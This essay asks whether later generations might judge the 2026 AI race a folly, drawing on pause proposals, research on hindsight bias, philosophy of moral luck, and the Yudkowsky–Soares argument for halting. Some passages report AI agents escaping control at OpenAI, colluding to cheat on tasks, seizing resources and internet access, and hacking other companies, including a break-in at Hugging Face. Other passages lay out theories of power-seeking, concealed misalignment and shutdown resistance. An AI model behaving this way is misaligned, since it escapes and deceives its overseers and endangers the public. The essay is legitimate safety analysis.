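# Would later generations call the AI race a folly? Hindsight and the arguments for pausing frontier AI

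## The AI race and what is meant by pausing it

The AI race is the competition among technology companies, and between the United States and China, to build more capable artificial intelligence first. In 2023 the people who wanted to halt it were mostly activists and academics. By the summer of 2026 more than a thousand employees of the competing companies had signed a statement of similar but milder concern, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but their companies kept competing. If the race ends badly, later generations will have an unusually full record of what its participants thought at the time, and they may well call it a folly. Whether they would be right depends partly on what alternatives the participants had, and therefore on what "pausing AI" would involve.

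### Frontier models and how they improve

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, are large language models, and developers train them in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning is what teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

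Developers can make AI more capable with more computing power (compute), better algorithms or better data. The largest training runs of 2025 probably took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. Limiting compute alone would not stop progress. As *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out, developers could still improve their data and algorithms even under a cap below the amount of compute they commonly use.

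Progress has also been 90 percent faster since April 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the best models on a single index of capability. Around that time, companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

AI itself is a newer source of speed. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. It is harder to tell how much this speeds up research, since coding is only part of the job. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to find out. Anthropic commissioned it from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR estimated Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved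 as much in one year as they would earlier have in two. METR attributed 80 percent of the speed-up to AI help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty". Outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Carried far enough, this would become recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps build a better successor and people do less and less of the work. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Such a machine is now called superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Salvaggio regards both the explosion and recursive self-improvement as speculative. According to Pigman (2026), in *Anthropic calls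 for pause of global AI development*, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet" and that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable, though it might come before most governments and institutions were ready for it.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A failure can stay hidden for a long time. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that a system's behaviour may diverge from its developers' intentions only once they give it more autonomy or capability. People tend to worry about alignment and recursive self-improvement together because a hidden fault in one model could pass into the successors it designs, perhaps too quickly for anyone to catch it.

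### Who is racing, and why

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, also competes. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall them afterwards. The gap between the two countries is small. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival.

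A company whose model falls behind can expect to lose customers, whose money helps pay for the next round of training. Investors have increased the amount at stake. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate from the news outlet The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those commitments run for years. The computers would still have some value during a pause that left existing models on sale, but the companies and their backers paid for them expecting rapid growth. Much of the public is now exposed too, because roughly 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

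Companies also compete for researchers, many of whom want to work on the strongest models. This competition does not always favour speed, because racing can also drive researchers away. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

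For the US government, the main motive is national security. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that same month, arguing that China would not and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. An official in Beijing could reason the same way about Washington. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. All the competitors might prefer slowing down together to racing, but each does worse by slowing down alone.

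### Five different demands

"Pausing AI" can stand for at least five demands, and people who support one of them often reject another.

| Demand | What it would restrict | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term pause | Training of models more capable than today's | On a date set in advance |
| Conditional pause | Training of models more capable than today's | When stated safety conditions hold |
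| Pacing | The speed at which capability grows | When safety work no longer needs the extra time |
| Ban on superintelligence | Development of AI far beyond human ability | When scientists and the public accept that it is safe, or never |
| Limit on deployment | Release of particular models | When the developer or the government clears them |

The best-known request for a fixed-term pause is the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. PauseAI, an activist movement, wants a conditional pause that lasts until developers know how to build such systems safely and under democratic control. A fixed-term pause can end before the safety problem is solved. A conditional pause avoids this, but somebody has to judge when the condition is met, and the judges may never agree.

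Either kind becomes a moratorium if states impose it by law or treaty. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a treaty regime in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, restrict research that could get around the limit, and monitor chips to check one another's compliance.

Under pacing, training continues. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a company that spends 20 percent of its compute on capabilities research instead of 66 percent, with 51 percent serving customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* lists other rules that the AI Futures Project has suggested. One would require a company to reserve 70 percent of its compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Another would impose a nine-month lag on the models a company uses for AI research. A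 third would have outside assessors hold a company to a maximum existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The example ceiling is 1 percent per company per month, and a company that stayed at it for a year would run a cumulative risk of about 11 percent.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something between pacing and a conditional pause. According to Kaplan, companies would adopt "common limits" on their models, and each would promise to stay below a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring how AI behaves. A company that reached each milestone in time would never have to stop.

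People can want to ban superintelligence without objecting to better medical software or chatbots. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. Legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills for a ban in September 2026. Opponents reply that nobody can say exactly where advanced AI ends and superintelligence begins. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and so proposes conservative limits on AI development well beforehand. A ban on superintelligence may therefore require halting much of the training that leads up to it.

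Limits on deployment are the only measure in the table that the US government has already tried. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers. Such limits slow the spread of a model but do not necessarily slow work on the next one. They also do not cover models that a company keeps for its own research, such as the internal prototype that took part in the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face that July.

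### From activists to company staff

The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the open letter, and put his job as a chief executive on hold to organise it. Its members first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, then at the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. In May 2024, protesters gathered in thirteen countries. Prominent scientists shared their concern, but AI companies continued to train larger models.

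Much of the pressure in 2026 came from what the companies disclosed about their own systems. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. Its co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal and no brake pedal. The company said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that its rivals would race ahead if it stopped alone.

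Pigman reports that some White House officials and people in the industry called Anthropic's warnings a strategy for slowing rivals. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the timing, since the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The suspicion is reasonable, although a pause that outsiders could verify would have bound Anthropic too.

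OpenAI's leaders also began to talk about slowing down after the Hugging Face break-in, which led the company to temporarily halt some of its training. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adjust. By September, Pachocki was writing that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for coordinated pacing.

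### The *Pacing the Frontier* statement

The statement that many of these people signed appeared on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and the *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) website later listed 1,386.

The signatories write that, in the leading companies' own view, the automation of AI research may not be far off. Nobody can say with confidence how much faster progress would then become, but the signatories see "a real risk" that capabilities will advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Companies, governments and the public may then need time to deal with new dangers, improve security and strengthen oversight. Competition discourages every company and every country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow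 the whole frontier together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, to make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

They ask for the option to slow down later, not for anybody to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". *The Closing Window* says that a government keeps the option to restrain AI if it could still impose sufficient restrictions after coming to believe that the risks were unacceptable. Someone who expected to need a slowdown within a year could sign the same text as someone who thought one was unlikely ever to be needed, which probably helps explain the length of the list.

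The signatories' comments vary accordingly. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary, and wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms for it without waiting for the government. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, supported the plan but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

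Support was also uneven across companies. On the first day, 533 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, according to the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted on GitHub as *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic supplied nearly half the names, although Google and Meta are much larger employers. Of the first-day signatories, 267 signed anonymously. The list does not show how many of their colleagues read the statement and declined to sign.

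Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Meta's chief scientist signed it, while on the same day the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for wide access to "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Endorsing the statement requires little of a company until somebody builds the tools and asks the company to slow down.

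A historian who finds the statement in fifty years will know that many people inside the race said publicly that they worried about where it was going, so they could hardly claim ignorance. But people can worry about a course and still have no better option, and their fears can turn out to be wrong. What would people looking back on this period be entitled to say about it?

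## When a past decision counts as folly

Calling the AI race a folly means more than saying it ended badly. In *The March of Folly* (1984), a study of governments that harmed themselves, the historian Barbara Tuchman defined folly fairly strictly, as a policy that works against the interest of the state or community pursuing it. *A Review of Barbara Tuchman's "The March of Folly"* (Strether, 2022) quotes her definition at length. Tuchman added three conditions. People at the time must have seen that the policy was counter-productive, because it is unfair to judge the past by the ideas of the present. A feasible alternative must have existed. The policy must also have belonged to a group, not to one ruler, and have outlasted any one political career. Tuchman's main cases were the Renaissance popes who provoked the Reformation, Britain's loss of its American colonies, and the American war in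 Vietnam.

The AI race meets some of these conditions. Many companies and two governments are taking part, it has continued under two American presidents, and participants have publicly warned about it. It is harder to say whose interest it damages and whether anyone had a workable alternative.

### Adapting Tuchman's test

Strether objects that states and communities do not have selves, so talk of their "self-interest" hides conflicts among their members. Reformers who hated the corruption of Tammany Hall, the political machine that long dominated New York City, would have judged that it met all of Tuchman's conditions for folly, but the people it served might have disagreed.

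AI companies raise the same problem. Suppose a company's owners and staff expect to gain enough from racing to justify their own share of the danger, while everybody else bears most of the risk. Racing would then be unjust to other people, but it would not be folly on the company's part. The race can be a folly only for a group that both receives the gains and bears the losses, and the obvious candidate is everyone the race affects. No government represents that group, and nobody adopted the race as its policy. The race grew out of separate decisions, each of which may have made sense to the people who made it. It can still count as folly if those people could have agreed on something better and did not seriously try.

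Another difficulty is that bold policies nearly always attract warnings, as a March 1984 review of Tuchman's book in The New York Review of Books points out. The American revolutionaries heard many warnings, some from allies such as John Dickinson, who refused to sign the Declaration of Independence. They were free and prosperous, and they were challenging the most powerful nation in the world. If they had lost, a historian could easily have made them an example of folly. The reviewer concludes that whether people look determined or "wooden-headed" afterwards depends on how events turn out, which nobody can predict. The British ministers whom Tuchman blames also thought they were acting rationally.

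Somebody has warned against almost every new technology, so warnings alone show little about AI. For a decision to count as folly, the critics must also have had good reasons, on the evidence of the time, and the people in charge must have lacked good answers. With that change, Tuchman's conditions can serve as a test for the AI race. If the race doesn't meet one of them, it may still deserve criticism, but not as folly.

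| Condition for folly | Fairer verdict if the condition fails |
|---|---|
| On a reasonable estimate at the time, racing was a bad bet for the people it affected | A sensible gamble, even if it ended in disaster |
| Well-informed people said so then, and gave good reasons | A mistake that few could have seen |
| A better alternative was workable | A trap that the participants could not escape |
| A group kept the policy up for years | One leader's blunder |

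### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

Nothing in the table depends on how the race ends. In practice, people find the ending very hard to leave out.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a series of medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of a heart condition that caused chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Counting only years of life, this was a good bet, since a 92 percent chance of about fifteen more years averages 13.8, compared with the ten he could expect without surgery.

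The students read two versions of the case, placed far apart in the questionnaire. The man recovered in one and died in the other. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the physician's decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias. They asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect such ratings, and seven said no, though all seven showed the bias themselves.

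A later experiment used a roulette wheel so that the person deciding could have no hidden knowledge. A man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. Participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. If he took the $200 instead, they thought better of him when the gamble would have lost than when it would have won.

In the last of the five experiments, outcomes misled people about which decision was better. Another student chose between an ordinary deck of cards and a "mystery" deck with an unknown share of red cards, and won $20 for drawing a red card. The student tried the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a loss, since a black card suggested that the mystery deck held fewer red ones, but it made less sense after a win. Yet participants became more willing to let the student choose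 for them after two wins, and less willing after two losses. The original experiment with medical cases had a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people and found the bias again.

All these participants knew the odds, but people judging the AI race will have to estimate them, and knowing the ending can distort the estimate. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Baruch Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He told some students nothing about how the war ended and told others that one of four possible endings was true, whether or not it was. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the description.

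In one group, students who did not know the result gave the British a 33.8 percent chance of victory, while those who had read that the British won gave them a 57.2 percent chance. Across six versions of the experiment, every reported ending seemed more likely to the people who had read it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats than did students who believed that the Gurkhas had won.

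Fischhoff then asked new participants to answer as if they did not know the ending. The gap narrowed only slightly, to 9.2 points. When others tried to guess what uninformed students had said, the gap was 8.7 points. People also misremember their own forecasts. In a related study, participants estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. Fischhoff warned that to an observer with hindsight, a decision-maker's bad luck can look like "incompetence, folly, or worse".

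The exact figures deserve some caution. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. Two failed, including one in 2025. The third, with 890 participants, reproduced the result of the experiment in which people tried to ignore what they knew.

If AI causes a catastrophe, hindsight bias would make the danger look more obvious than it was, and outcome bias would make the people who took the risk look more foolish. If all goes well, both biases would make the decision to race look better, and those who asked for a pause might look hysterical. Forecasts written down and dated beforehand are a partial remedy, because nobody has to reconstruct them from memory.

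Baron and Hershey point out that people judging a decision often don't know what the decision-maker knew, and a bad outcome is then a reasonable clue that the decision was flawed. This is why governments investigate space shuttle accidents and not successful launches. The same reasoning applies to AI companies as long as their internal risk estimates stay secret. Once historians can read those estimates, the outcome should matter much less to their verdict.

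### Recklessness that ends well

Blame seems to depend on outcomes even when the person judging a decision knows everything about it. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel imagines a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the sidewalk. If the sidewalk is empty, the driver is guilty of a fairly minor offense, but if people are standing there, the driver kills them and faces much harsher blame and probably a manslaughter charge. The driver was equally reckless in both cases and had no control over whether anyone was there.

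Most people accept that nobody deserves blame for what lies outside their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025) calls this the Control Principle. Moral luck occurs when someone deserves praise or blame for something that depended partly on factors beyond their control. Nagel distinguishes luck in how actions turn out, in the circumstances a person faces, in the character a person has, and in the earlier causes of what a person does. At least the first two kinds affect the people running AI companies today, who face a decision most people in history never had to make about whether to build a machine that might outthink everyone.

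The philosopher Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "moral luck", thought that luck could affect whether a decision was justified at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes his best-known case, which is loosely based on the painter Paul Gauguin. Gauguin abandons his family to pursue his art and cannot know whether he will become a great painter. On Williams' view, only success could justify the choice, and success depends partly on luck. Someone who applied this view to AI could say that the race will have been justified if it ends in abundance and unjustified if it ends in ruin, and that nobody can know which until afterwards.

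Nagel agrees that results can change what a person has done. Someone who leaves a baby in a running bath has done something awful if the baby drowns, but has only been careless if the baby is fine. Nagel also thinks, however, that some things are "so risky, that no results can make them all right". An AI company that exposed everyone alive to a large chance of death for a modest gain in speed would probably have done such a thing, even if nobody died.

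Others deny that luck affects how much blame a person deserves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman separates what a person is responsible for from how blameworthy the person is. In his view, the drunk driver who kills someone is responsible for more than the one who hits nothing, but they are equally blameworthy. Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery suggest that many people agree when they compare two such cases. Participants who saw only one case blamed the person more if the harm was greater, largely because they assumed the person had been more negligent.

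Later generations will see only one AI race with one ending. They won't be able to compare it with a version in which the same decisions led somewhere else, so they may well infer negligence or prudence from the result. But the charge of folly concerns the quality of the decision. Driving drunk is just as foolish when the driver gets home safely, and we can say so without solving the whole puzzle of moral luck.

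### Why survivors are poor judges

Extinction would distort the verdict further, since it leaves nobody to give one. Suppose that 100 worlds each take a 20 percent risk of extinction to get superintelligence sooner. On average, 20 of them die out, and people in the other 80 look back on a gamble that paid off. If the risk had been only 1 percent, about 99 worlds would survive, and people there would see the same thing.

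Survival is therefore weak evidence of how big the risk was. Suppose a historian starts out thinking that a 20 percent risk and a 1 percent risk are equally plausible. The chance of surviving is 0.80 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. After learning that humanity survived, the historian should lower the probability that the risk was 20 percent from one half to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.99), or about 45 percent. Some philosophers think that even this small change is too much, since nobody could have been alive to observe the alternative. Fischhoff similarly remarks that people can argue afterwards about how likely nuclear war was in the 1960s, but the only estimate they can definitely rule out is 100 percent.

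Misreading the result could be dangerous. If the 80 surviving worlds conclude that they chose well and take an equal risk again, about 64 will be left. After five such gambles in all, about 33 will be left, each with a perfect record.

Many possible AI failures would leave people alive to judge the decisions that led to them. An engineered pandemic might kill a tenth of humanity, or a small group might use AI to take power and keep it. Survivors of a pandemic would have good reason to be angry, but outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, would make their verdict too harsh. They would probably condemn their leaders as fools even if the risk had been small and sensible to take. People living under a lasting dictatorship might not be free to condemn anyone, and after a few generations they might not want to.

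Survivors can judge a past decision better if they look at the process as well as the outcome. They can ask how often an AI system got out of its developers' control, and whether a safeguard or an accident stopped it each time. If they find a dozen narrow escapes in their records, they have good evidence that the risk was high. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 will be part of any such record.

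### Approval from people who owe their lives to the past

Even if things go well and people in 2200 are sincerely glad that nobody paused AI, their gladness might not vindicate the decision not to pause. Harman (2009) explains why in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*.

Harman considers a fourteen-year-old girl who is deciding whether to have a child. She knows that motherhood will be much harder for her now than it would be later, and that it may keep her from getting a good education. She also knows that once she has the child, she will love him and won't wish she had waited. If future gladness justified a choice, it would justify both having this child and waiting, because she would also be glad if she had a different child in her twenties.

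Harman thinks the mistake goes deeper than this. The mother's later gladness is reasonable because she loves a particular child who would not exist otherwise. At fourteen she does not yet love anyone in that way, so she has no such reason to prefer having the child now. What we can reasonably prefer depends on whom we love, so her later preference can be sound even though her earlier choice was poor.

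Being glad of a decision later is sometimes good evidence that it was right. In Harman's simplest example, someone spends an evening finishing a paper instead of going to a movie, and is glad the next day because working really was the better choice. If people in 2200 approved of the decision not to pause AI, their approval would also be good evidence if it rested on reasons an outsider could share, such as careful evidence that a pause would have led to many deaths and made nobody safer. It would be much weaker evidence if it came from love of their own families and way of life.

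Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, extends the point from single lives to history. Wallace treats full regret about an event as a preference that it had gone otherwise, and affirmation as the opposite preference. If we affirm the existence of the people we love, Wallace argues, we are committed to affirming whatever their existence depended on. For many people that includes wars and forced migrations, because these determined which of their ancestors met. Wallace accepts that our attachments may commit us to affirming atrocities, and calls this conclusion "a modest form of nihilism". Nagel, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, called it careful and "occasionally outrageous".

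Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The View from Here* explains that Wallace thinks a person can be unable to regret an action and still believe it was unjustified at the time. One need not accept all of Wallace's view to see that people in 2200 might feel no regret about the AI race and still conclude that their ancestors should not have run it. To learn their opinion of the decision, we would have to ask whether they think it was justified, not whether they regret it.

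The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) how widely this problem applies. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so even a slight change in when a couple conceives would produce a different child. A policy that affects a whole society changes who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or two, nobody alive would have existed if society had chosen differently. Parfit imagines a society that uses up its resources, leaving its distant descendants with lives that are worse but still worth living. These descendants cannot say the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

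The same would be true of the AI race and of a pause. Each would lead to different people being born, and most of them could be glad of the decision that led to their existence. Parfit thought such decisions were still open to criticism, since the society that wasted its resources seems to have done something wrong even if it harmed no particular person. Explaining what makes it wrong is harder, and Parfit never felt that anyone had fully done so. A historian in 2200 could likewise judge that the race was a bad bet without wishing it hadn't happened.

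### What hindsight can still teach

Some of what later generations say will deserve weight, because they will know things that people today do not, including facts about the present. Archives may show whether the Chinese government would have accepted a verified limit on training in 2026, or whether American officials ever seriously asked. Such evidence would help establish whether a workable alternative existed. If one existed but nobody at the time could have discovered it, the participants made a mistake without being foolish. If they could have discovered it with a few months of diplomacy and did not bother, that counts against them.

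People also learn more from outcomes when similar decisions come up repeatedly. Baron and Hershey note that someone who draws several cards from a mystery deck learns what is in it. Similarly, later generations may see many AI systems succeed and fail, learn how hard alignment was, and use that knowledge to make better decisions of their own. But to judge the people of 2026, they would still have to ask how much of it anyone could have worked out then.

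A more troubling reason to listen to later generations is that people often fail to notice the worst things they are doing. The philosopher Evan Williams argued in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that present-day societies are probably guilty of some serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it. Almost every past society was, and many people who kept slaves or persecuted religious minorities thought they were behaving decently. A society can also go wrong in a great many ways, such as misjudging whose interests count or what harms those interests, and is unlikely to avoid them all.

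Tuchman's test would miss a wrong of this kind. Because it is based on what contemporaries recognised, it protects people from unfair blame but also excuses a society in which hardly anyone thought to object. Later generations might therefore find that the AI race was no folly in Tuchman's sense and still condemn it, perhaps for a reason that neither side of the present argument has considered. Because societies may not recognise their own wrongs, Evan Williams argued that they should put more effort into finding them and stay able to change course quickly once they do.

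## The case for stopping now

Some people who want to halt frontier training think disaster is nearly certain if it continues. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known argument for that view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades, and Soares is its president. Others want to stop because they think even a modest chance of extinction is too much to impose on everyone alive. If either argument was good on the evidence available in 2026, later generations will find it hard to say that nobody could have known better.

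### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Engineers who have to show that a reactor or an aircraft is safe often write a safety case, which breaks the overall claim into smaller ones that others can check. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, did the same for the book's claim of danger. In their version it has four premises:

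1. Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques, because capability grows with compute and data and no barrier will stop it in time.
2. A superintelligence built this way would not be aligned with human survival. Nobody can fully specify or inspect the goals that training produces, most goals give a system reason to seek power, and a system that was merely indifferent to people could still kill them.
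3. It would overpower the people overseeing it, by escaping containment and gaining a decisive advantage over humanity.
4. The failure would be irreversible. Nobody gets a second try after extinction, and the system would hide its misalignment until people had already lost control.

If all four are true, building superintelligence with current techniques leads to catastrophe, whoever builds it.

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI progress has no obvious reason to stop at the human level. In three days, AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to playing better than any person. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who shares much of MIRI's worry, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that sceptics have kept naming barriers to deep learning and researchers have overcome each one within a couple of years.

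The argument for expecting misalignment starts from how developers make AI systems. They reward behavior rather than writing a model's goals directly, and the training process finds some internal machinery that produces that behavior. MIRI distinguishes choosing the right goal for an AI (outer alignment) from getting any chosen goal into it (inner alignment), and considers the second problem more fundamental. Its main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favored whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat rather than a wish to have as many descendants as possible. That taste served them well until people learned to make junk food. Similarly, an AI might acquire goals that match its developers' wishes during training but stop matching them once it can do things that were impossible before.

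A wrong goal matters more in a system that pursues it persistently. The chess program Stockfish works around whatever its opponent does, without having any feelings about the opponent. MIRI expects any AI that can complete long and difficult projects to treat obstacles similarly, and being shut down or retrained would be an obstacle to almost any goal. People would also be using land, energy and materials that the system could put to other uses, so it would not need to hate them to remove them.

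To show why people would lose the conflict, MIRI suggests imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would still take time, but it expects such minds to need fewer of them, much as designers of space probes plan carefully because each test is expensive. MIRI is also unpersuaded by some economists' hope that AI would keep people around to trade with, since people did not go on trading with horses after the automobile arrived.

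The most important claim in the case for stopping now is that failure would be irreversible. Engineers have always built things they did not fully understand and learned from the ones that broke. AI developers could likewise correct a misaligned system in the next version, but only if its failure were recoverable. Otherwise, they have to get alignment right on the first AI that could take over, using what they learned from weaker systems that had no real chance to. MIRI's pessimism about alignment depends heavily on this point.

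The most disputed claim is that superintelligence would be misaligned. Many people who accept that it is coming and could defeat us think developers have a decent chance of making it safe.

The argument needs all four premises, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 41 percent. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments act, which requires the four premises to average more than 97 percent. A reader can therefore find every step likely and still think the book's title overconfident, though even a 41 percent risk would be appalling.

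Barrett and colleagues note that the call for a treaty rests on two further claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now, which the book defends far less fully. Someone who accepts the main argument might instead hope that researchers will switch to a safer way of training AI. MIRI argues that the matter is urgent because nobody can predict where the point of no return lies, and because AI will become harder to switch off as economies come to depend on it. It wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence and, as a first step, an "off switch", meaning the monitoring, legal powers and plans that governments would need to shut down frontier projects.

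### Untested theory and well-behaved models

Lawfare's reviewer called the book's central thesis unproven because Yudkowsky and Soares cannot settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The critiques listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* include "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

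The complaint is partly right. Barrett and colleagues sort systems by how well anyone can check claims about them. Engineers can test a machine that already exists. For a new model of airliner that hasn't been built yet, they can reason from its predecessors and from mature theory. Superintelligence has no predecessors or mature theory, so the case rests on analogy, history and theoretical argument, which Barrett and colleagues call "weak and contested chains, but not absent".

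In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an AI agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. It had learned a goal that looked right during training but was not the one they intended. Barrett and colleagues count this as support for the argument, but note that researchers disagree about whether the result carries over to large language models.

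MIRI replies that nobody could test a theory of how superintelligence behaves without building one and giving it a real opportunity to take over. If the theory were wrong, the test would kill the people running it. This is a fair answer to a demand for proof, but if no safe test could refute MIRI's prediction, safe tests can't give it much support either. MIRI's stronger point is that the companies' hopes are untested too. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". Companies have developed new methods since, but they have had no superintelligence to test them on.

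*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the book's first anniversary, describes how AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents had worked together to cheat on tasks and to obtain resources and internet access. This fits the prediction that systems with quite narrow aims will seek power that nobody meant them to have. It fits less well with the prediction that people will get no usable warning, since people discovered what the agents were doing and regained control. MIRI had anticipated this objection, arguing that the first systems to cross a dangerous threshold will be bad at the new behavior and that observers will wrongly conclude the behavior is harmless.

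A harder objection is that today's models seem to behave better than the argument would suggest. They mostly follow instructions and talk sensibly about ethics. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil agreed on a good deal when they debated in November 2026, but differed over how much it matters that current AIs "seem to be pretty nice".

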